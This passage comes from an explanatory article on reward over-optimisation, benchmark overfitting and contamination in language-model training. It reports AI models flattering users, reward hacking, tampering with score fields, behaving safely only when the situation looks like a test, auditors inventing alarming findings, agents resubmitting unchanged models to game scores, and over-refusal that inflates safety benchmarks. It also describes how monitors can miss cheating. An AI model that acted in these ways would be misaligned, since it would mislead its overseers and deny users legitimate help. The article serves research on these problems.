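Most teams also look at breakdowns, however. Splitting a safety test by six policy categories and twelve languages produces 72 scores, and splitting helpfulness by task adds more. With 500 checkpoints, log *k* is about 6, well below 72. But nobody knows the constant *C* for a real test, so the comparison doesn't prove that the team needs the larger test. The 72 scores will also tend to rise and fall together, which leaves room for fewer separate winning checkpoints than the mathematical worst case assumes.

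A more immediate problem with breakdowns is that each score comes from few prompts. If the safety test's 2,880 prompts are split evenly across 72 combinations of category and language, each combination has 40, and a single extra violation raises its violation rate by 2.5 points. Some of the 72 rates will improve by chance at almost every checkpoint.

This does the most damage when a team uses the breakdown to choose which checkpoint to keep. The team might keep one checkpoint because harassment scores improved in Hindi, and the next because medical answers improved in Spanish. Both gains may be luck, even though each choice sounds reasonable. It is safer to use the breakdown to decide what to work on, and to choose the checkpoint by the rule the team set beforehand. When one combination matters in its own right, such as child safety in a particular language, the team can confirm an improvement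 on a few hundred new prompts.

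## When the training signal is pushed too far

In reinforcement learning the score is the reward, so even a small fault in it can change how the model behaves. If the reward model slightly overrates long answers, the language model learns to write longer and longer answers, and its reward keeps rising after readers have stopped benefiting. This is reward over-optimisation, which means pushing a score so far that the quality it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Fresh prompts can expose overfitting to a test set, but not this problem, because the reward model overrates long answers on those prompts too.

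### Gold and proxy reward models

To find out when the decline starts, someone has to judge answers from many points in training, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by having a large reward model play the part of the human raters:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters compared pairs of answers, and its verdicts counted as the truth.
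2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those verdicts.
3. They optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the proxy picks its favourite.
4. They scored the results with the gold model as well as the proxy.

The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

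To describe how far optimisation had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the optimised model gives an answer *y*, π₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and the average is over the optimised model's answers. If every answer the optimised model writes has become ten times as likely as before, the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

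The results were simplest in terms of the square root of this number, *d*. With α and β as constants fitted to the data, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.1 for best-of-*n*. The true reward is then

| Distance *d* | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
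| True reward | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0 | −2.4 |

The peak is at *d* = α/2β = 5, where the reward is 2.5. At *d* = 10 the model is no better than when it started, and beyond that it is worse. Halving β would move the peak out to *d* = 10 and double its height. (The round numbers are only for illustration. Reaching *d* = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt, and Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2.)

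The reinforcement learning curve also rises and falls, but it declines more gradually. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the reward peaks at 1.36 when *d* = 2.7 and returns to zero at *d* = 7.4. The constants and distances are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so a team could optimise against them for longer. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters didn't make the peak come earlier.

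Gao and colleagues offer separate explanations for the two parts of the formula. The first is that some of what the proxy rewards is noise. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, then on average half of any rise in the score is a rise in true quality. This noise makes progress slower than it looks, but it can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, length might indicate quality among ordinary answers but not among answers three times as long.

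### What has held up with newer models

In 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how far a team can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. For *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* on the KL divergence, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

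$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Optimising against a reward model is like picking the best of many random draws, and the best of *N* draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of log *N*. A set of *M* comparisons contains information about at most 2*M* answers, so optimisation can't reliably do better than picking the best of those. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M* and raises this limit by about 41%. A team that raises *K* well above log *M* gains nothing more from its data and risks over-optimising.

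The formula fitted the results for the smallest proxy very well (R² = 0.992), but plain log *M* fitted almost as well (0.990). The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root, although the larger proxies did favour the square root. The trend persisted when noise reversed about a third of the preference labels. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-*n* and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, without training a model or collecting human ratings. They also cite research that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The general shape has held up well, but there is no reason to expect the constants that Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-3 models to apply today.

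There is much less evidence on rubric rewards. *SciLENS* (2026) describes a scientific research agent trained for 1,200 steps on a composite of rubric scores. Its reward rose steeply and levelled off at about 80, which the paper treats as confirmation that the training worked. But the proxy score also rises during over-optimisation, so a rising reward curve doesn't show whether the agent got better at research or just learned what the grader rewards.

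In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. One reward scored how concerning the investigation's findings were, and another gave a pass or fail on models with a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to state conclusions it had not established.

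Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. Trained this way, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality on a held-out evaluation, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also had to be trained on models with nothing to find, or it would have raised too many false alarms. One auditing experiment isn't enough to tell whether comparisons are generally safer, but a judge comparing two investigations may more easily notice when one lacks evidence for its conclusion.

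Over-optimisation doesn't always lower other scores, so a team that watches only for a drop in its benchmarks can miss it. In the four test environments of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models learned shortcuts such as overstating the correctness of their answers, or behaving safely only when the situation looked like a test. In some cases, ordinary performance stayed level or improved while the shortcut became more common.

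### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a released product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the update got through testing.

OpenAI's updates typically combine many changes that it has tested separately. This one included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. The signal is informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting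 sycophancy.

Changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. Suppose an honest answer receives 0.3 more total reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.12. Any one change alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.18, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.06, and training then steadily reinforces flattery.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the release:

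- Its offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, where a small number of users tried the new model, they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were more worried about the change in tone and style, and none of the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy.

No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good scores and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

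The A/B tests were a weaker check than they seemed, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. A model that learns to get approval through flattery will score well on both the reward and the tests. Testing with more users would not have helped, because it would have measured the same short-term approval more precisely.

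OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

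OpenAI then announced changes to its process. It would add sycophancy evaluations to release testing. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. OpenAI would also give spot checks more weight and release some updates to volunteers first. These changes are sensible, though a sycophancy evaluation mainly guards against a failure OpenAI already knows about. Giving more weight to testers' impressions is probably the more important change, because testers could notice a problem that nobody has written a test for.

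In their experiments with gold models, Gao and colleagues assumed that the labels were correct and that the proxy learned them imperfectly. In the ChatGPT episode, the labels themselves were part of the problem. A user can sincerely prefer a harmful answer, so even a perfect model of thumbs-up ratings would have rewarded flattery. Gao and colleagues named the gap between raters' choices and what people actually want as the main limitation of their study.

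### Models that work out what the grader wants

Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on those beliefs. The grader can be a reward model, a program that runs tests on code, or a monitor that checks the finished product. A model can learn to write long answers without being reward-seeking, because training can reinforce them even if the model doesn't represent the grader.

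Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one do the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for misaligned behaviour, found a way to separate them:

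1. They made two copies of a checkpoint.
2. They fine-tuned the first copy on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. A typical pair of styles was an ordinary loop and a list comprehension, a compact way of writing a loop in Python.
3. They fine-tuned the second copy on the same kind of documents with the preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

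If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" is 40 percentage points. A model that followed the user instead of the grader would have a negative gap. Comparing two copies with opposite beliefs also cancels out any effect of the documents making one style more familiar. The researchers taught the beliefs through fine-tuning because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

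They applied this to checkpoints from a run in which OpenAI trained its o3 model for capability, without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, tended to grow during training. When the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little. The later checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to graders, rather than to authority in general.

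Code style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turned out to require it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For the late checkpoint, 87% was close to the rate before this fine-tuning. The striking change therefore came from the other set of documents, which made the model almost always keep its promise. The model might not do so if it thought nobody was grading honesty. A second honesty test, which pressured the model to falsify records, gave a similar result.

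*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the study, includes a more obvious example. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly. The method therefore seems to measure something real. But the main result comes from a single training run, the trend was stronger in some evaluations than others, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model would have.

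*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the result in Ai2's Olmo 3, comparing the model before and after its reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, so it isn't decisive, but it is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning of this kind produces reward-seekers. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training for the effect to appear.

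### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A behaviour can only spread in reinforcement learning if the model already tries it sometimes and it earns more than the alternatives. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for this under GRPO, the algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. If a behaviour appears in a share π of answers and scores *Ā* above the group average, in units of the group's spread, each batch strengthens it by an amount proportional to

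$$\pi \times \bar{A}$$

Suppose one habit appears in 30% of answers with an advantage of 0.2, and another appears in 2% with an advantage of 1.5. Multiplying frequency by advantage gives the common habit the stronger push at first, 0.06 against 0.03. But if the rare habit reaches 10% of answers and keeps its advantage, its push rises to 0.15. A developer who measured only frequency before reinforcement learning would not see that the rare habit could overtake the common one. The report found that frequency and advantage together predicted the outcome more accurately than frequency alone, so a team can look for potential problems before the run starts.

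*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, sets out a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

*Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy model of training, argues that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose that on each kind of task, 10% of answers use a trick that works only on that kind, and 1% use reward-seeking, meaning the model works out what the grader rewards. Both earn the same advantage. With one kind of task, training reinforces the trick ten times as much as reward-seeking. With 100 kinds, each trick appears in only 0.1% of all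 answers, while reward-seeking still appears in 1% and is reinforced on every kind. Reward-seeking draws level with each trick at ten kinds of task, or at 100 if it starts at 0.1% of answers.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* behaves in much the same way. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. If the hypothesis is right, it is awkward for developers, who usually add variety for good reasons, such as stopping a model from relying on a quirk of one test. The growing gap in the o3 checkpoints is compatible with the hypothesis, but Højmark and colleagues followed one run and did not compare more and less varied training. A direct test would make that comparison with the total amount of training held fixed.

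### Limits on distance and early stopping

The oldest remedy is to keep the model close to its starting point. Developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that each answer earns

$$r(y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

With λ = 0.1, an answer that training has made ten times as likely loses about 0.23 points. Training therefore favours a change from the original model's behaviour only if the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

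Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the model moved, but the gold score at that distance was no better than without a penalty. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Still, it suggests using the penalty to control how far training goes and finding another way to improve the reward.

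A team that stops training early has to know when the true score peaks. The reward can't show this because it keeps rising past the peak, and the formulas help only if the team can estimate α and β from true scores. In practice, that means saving checkpoints at intervals and having people compare their answers with the starting model's. A development evaluation can replace these comparisons more cheaply if it doesn't share the reward's faults. If its grader also favoured long answers, its scores would keep improving past the peak, much as the A/B test results did for GPT-4o.

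### Fresh reward models and several at once

Developers can also replace the reward model during training. They collect ratings of the current model's answers and train a new reward model on them, so it learns to score the unusual answers that the old one scored too highly. If training covers a distance *d* in *k* equal stages with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that the true reward is β*d* log *k* higher than with a single reward model.

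With the earlier values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single reward model yields no gain at *d* = 7.4. Four used in succession over the same total distance would yield about 5.1. This calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. It also can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. Dai and colleagues had good results with fresh ratings, but this is only weak support because they also changed other things between rounds. Fresh ratings also don't correct a bias in the raters. New thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users every week would still have favoured responses that flattered them.

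Another option is to train several reward models and give an answer a high reward only if they all rate it highly. One model may overrate a strange answer, but five models whose errors differ are less likely to all overrate it. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which such ensembles reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues, who wrote one of them in 2023, say in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained on similar ratings tend to share mistakes, so an ensemble does little to correct a preference for length or formatting that all its members have learned.

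### Rules and monitors

Developers don't need a learned reward when a program can check the answer. A program that compares a final number with the correct one gives no extra credit for headings or flattery. But it also ignores the rest of the answer, which is how "No. 0 1 2 3 4," earned full credit. Models in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* copied text to raise automatic scores and manipulated a score field that they could reach. Such checks are therefore most useful when the checked part is nearly everything the user wants, as in arithmetic, and the model can't alter the checker.

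Some developers add a monitor that flags cheating during training so that they can penalise it. But the penalty falls only on cheating that the monitor detects, which can favour cheating that it misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose a method called GRAFT to avoid this. GRAFT still trains the model on flagged answers, but stores what the model learns from them in a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training.

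In Hu and colleagues' experiments, deleting the parameters also prevented some kinds of cheating that the monitor had never flagged, and the model still learned the intended task. This is probably because flagged and unflagged cheating have enough in common to be stored in the same parameters. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, so we don't yet know whether this works on a model that can reason about the monitor.

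## Do gains on a benchmark carry over to other tests?

Suppose a team trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and its score on a public jailbreak benchmark rises from 60% to 85%. On fresh prompts of the same kind it scores 84%, so hardly any of the gain is luck or overfitting to particular prompts. The team still needs other tests to find out whether the model has learned to recognise harmful requests in any wording, only to refuse the kind of wording this benchmark uses, or just to refuse more requests in general.

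### Ten failures, several benchmarks each

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows programme, had AI agents do the hill-climbing. They chose ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks and prompt injection (obeying instructions that someone has hidden in a file or web page the model is reading). For each failure they picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and three to five benchmarks. The agents then worked as follows:

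1. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one reads earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
2. A monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scores the trained model. The agent sees the scores but never the test questions.
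5. The agent posts its result for the others and starts again.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{untrained score}}{1 - \text{untrained score}}$$

A model that goes from 60% to 70% has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. A check also rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction following.

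The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total. To check whether the gains carried over, Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. It tested the same failure in a different setting. For prompt injection, for example, the hidden benchmark used a model with tools, and for hallucination it used a different collection of summaries. (For power seeking, it was just a set of new games from a benchmark that the agents had already climbed, which is an easier test to pass.)

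For all ten failures, the method that scored best on the agents' benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one model generates a scenario and converses with the target model to elicit the bad behaviour. A judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (best) to 10. The agents' methods improved the rating for almost every failure, whether the conversation had one, three or five turns. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

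The audits are the cleanest of these results because nobody used them to choose anything. For the audits and the larger models, Chen and colleagues chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. That made the benchmark a development set for this choice, so the larger models' scores on it may be slightly inflated.

The improvements came with worse instruction following in all ten runs, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The gate mostly missed this because it tested instruction following on only 200 prompts, too few to reject a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. That was enough to rule out a collapse, but a team that cared about helpfulness would need a stricter gate.

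Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and luck inflates the agents' figure because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The blog version from August 2026 had a more confident title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

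### One benchmark at a time

When Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents only a single prompt-injection benchmark to optimise against, the gains did not carry over to two others. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was given. On the other two, the same method made the model slightly worse in one case (−11.9% of the gap closed) and barely changed it in the other (2.0%).

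That was a single run, so they repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each optimising against a different benchmark. The teams scored 453 methods in total.

| Benchmark climbed | Gap closed by a typical agent's best method | Gap closed by methods accepted for refusals | Gap closed by methods rejected for over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | 28.6% | 80.1% |
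| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | not given | not given |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | 43.1% | 95.2% |

When the researchers ran each team's winner on three held-out refusal benchmarks, the average score changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For every team, scores rose on one of these benchmarks and fell on the other two.

In the last two columns, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed far more of the gap than methods that didn't. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, against the gate's minimum of 58%. A team that optimised for HarmBench scores without counting unjustified refusals would have chosen one of the models that refuse too much.

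Optimising against several benchmarks at once doesn't remove this temptation. In two further experiments, twelve agents spent a week improving a larger model, with 32 or 72 billion parameters, on ten kinds of harm at once. The score came from the Petri audit and rewarded broad improvement, so a score of 20 could mean that the model had closed about a fifth of the gap on all ten. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6. The best rejected method scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten harms, but it refused too many harmless requests. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. Most of the conflict was between reducing harm and staying helpful, with little between the ten kinds of harm.

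These joint runs provide little evidence about carry-over, because the agents optimised against the same audit that measured the result. An early trial on a far more capable model has the same limitation. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its audit score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Scores for both versions on a test that Sonnet 5 was not optimising against would help show whether the gain carries over.

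### Why the audit gains levelled off

A higher benchmark score didn't always lead to a better audit. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues ranked the accepted methods with positive scores, picked four from different points in the ranking, and audited each 100 times.

| Method | Deception rating | Prompt-injection rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
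| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the top method gained 6.6 points and a method in the middle of the ranking gained 6.2. On deception, the top method did no better than the middle one, and a method near the bottom did worse than no training, despite its positive benchmark score.

Chen and colleagues suggest three possible explanations but haven't tested any of them. There may be a limit to what models can learn from the benchmarks, beyond which further gains no longer correspond to anything in the audit. Or the models may have reached their own limit, since all of them are small and each method had only half an hour of training. Or nothing may have levelled off, and the audit rating may improve by a fixed amount each time the benchmark score doubles. If each doubling adds one point, going from 2% of the gap closed to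 16% takes three doublings and adds three points, but going from 16% to 24% adds only 0.6.

Some of the top method's lead over the middle one is probably also luck, which an audit wouldn't reproduce.

Which explanation is right matters to a team deciding when to stop. The team should add new benchmarks if the current ones can no longer register improvement, but train longer or move to a larger model if the models are the limit. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to show which explanation is right. Still, the table is a good reason to audit a few intermediate checkpoints as well as the highest-scoring one.

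### Training on beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (OpenAI, June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues started with a list of fifteen traits they wanted, rather than with benchmarks. The traits included truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible steps and openness to correction. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering, and wrote criteria for a good answer.

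They trained two models with the same amount of computing. The first used OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. The second used the same data with 5% replaced by the new conversations, and was rewarded there for answers that met the criteria. On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. They also compared the models on 53 evaluations of safety, honesty and health advice that other people had built for other purposes. The second model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three of the losses were statistically significant.

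Some of those evaluations cover the same subjects as the training conversations, so the researchers also trained a model on health conversations alone. It beat the standard model on 17 of 19 evaluations, most of them on subjects far from health. On a test with impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, the score for honest behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Another control used the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. It did not significantly improve results on any of ten evaluations, whereas the trait reward had improved seven. The gains therefore came from what the training rewarded, not just from the new prompts.

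This looks like the opposite of the result for single jailbreak benchmarks, but a subject such as health is much broader than a single benchmark. The health training rewarded good judgement in many different conversations, whereas each jailbreak team tried about 150 methods on one fixed test and kept the highest-scoring one. The two studies also used different models and training methods, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters.

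There are a few reasons to discount the 9.1-point gain somewhat. The trait-trained model refused more often, in 23.9% of answers on the alignment evaluations (up from 13.2%) and 2.7% in everyday chats (up from 1.5%). When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that neither model had refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals explain only part of the gain. The error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs, so a second pair of runs might have given a different result. The trained model also gained 7.1 points on a software engineering benchmark, which is rather a lot for training that mostly concerned good conduct.

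The sixteen evaluations with prompts from real users are especially useful because a model is less likely to recognise such prompts as a test. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 evaluations must have been about 11.5 points. The real prompts may have left less room for improvement, or part of the gain may depend on prompts that look like tests.

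Jagadeesh and colleagues also measured how well one alignment evaluation predicts another. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between pairs of evaluations was 0.11, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. So if one checkpoint beats another on a deception test, a team has learned very little about which would do better on, say, a sycophancy test.

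### Narrow fitting in coding benchmarks

Public coding benchmarks are a larger-scale example, because many developers train for the same ones. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives the code of a real Python project and a description of a problem. It changes the code, and unit tests then check the result (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a position paper from the software company JetBrains, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven public models that other groups had fine-tuned on such tasks.

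All seven fine-tuned models had gained 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. Shibaev and colleagues tested them on three new tasks based on Django, which supplies 46% of the benchmark's problems, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. The table shows, in percentage points, how four of them compare with the model they all started from.

| Fine-tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a function | Complete a function | Repair a function | LiveCodeBench |
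|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |

Across the seven models and four tests, scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons. Repair scores dropped even though SWE-bench Verified is also about fixing faulty code. Some models could no longer follow a different answer format, but most followed it and still did no better. Shibaev and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on each Django task separately. Each fine-tuned model improved on the task it was trained on, but scores fell in 13 of the 18 comparisons on other tasks.

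They conclude that there was little carry-over, but their results are slightly more positive than that, as six of the seven public models got better at writing functions, by up to 4.7 points. Many of the changes are small, and each was measured with one attempt per problem. The models are fairly small and old by the standards of late 2026, and a developer that trains on many kinds of task at once would probably see fewer losses. Still, a team that looked only at the first column would have thought its model had become far better at programming.

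OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 but stopped recommending it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated". The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining problems were hard or faulty. It audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions.

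Multiplying the two percentages gives about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem properly could score as little as 84%. To score much higher, it would have to meet requirements that the task descriptions don't mention. That is easier for a model that saw the solutions in training, so differences between the highest scores could reflect contamination more than skill.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too, and now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

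### Models that recite the test

Contamination is usually hard to prove, because developers rarely publish their training data. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a paper from November, found a direct way to show it in some models. They tested four base models (models without fine-tuning):

1. They gave the model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark.
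2. They let it keep writing after it had answered, so it went on to produce more questions in the same format.
3. They checked whether those questions were real ones from the same test set. A match counted only if the question, any answer options and the correct answer were all the same, apart from capital letters and spacing.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in order. Across the experiment, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a coding test, along with the official solutions. In one problem it copied the misspelling "examble". It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems.

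A model can occasionally reproduce a test item without having seen it in training. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one sentence can guess the other. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of it, which Qin and colleagues don't treat as evidence of a leak.

To see how much the leaks mattered, they marked every recited question wrong and recalculated the average over 20 benchmarks.

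| Base model | HumanEval recited | Original average | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. But the adjusted score isn't a measure of ability either, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, the adjustment cuts ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%. The model recited about 80% of the problems, so the 17% comes from the remaining 20%, of which it solved about 86%. The adjusted score clearly understates its ability, but 86% could be too high, because the model may have seen the remaining problems in training without reciting them.

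A fine-tuned model's output can also show what it was trained on. Terminal-Bench, a test for agents, has hidden checks that the task descriptions don't fully state. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When Qin and colleagues prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the exact range of notes for each of the four voices, which appears only in the hidden checks. A good musician might have guessed these ranges, so it helps to compare the model with the earlier Kimi K3. Under the same prompting, K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 51.5% of tasks and K3 on 9.1%. When they solved the tasks normally, the rates were 14.3% and 1.6%. An automatic judge made these counts, but the difference between the models is large.

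### Altered items

Changing a question can help show whether a model has memorised the answer or can work it out. In a well-known GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18. If she eats five instead, she earns $14. A model that can do the sum should find the new version no harder. An answer of $18 probably comes from memorising the original, whereas $16 would suggest an ordinary mistake.

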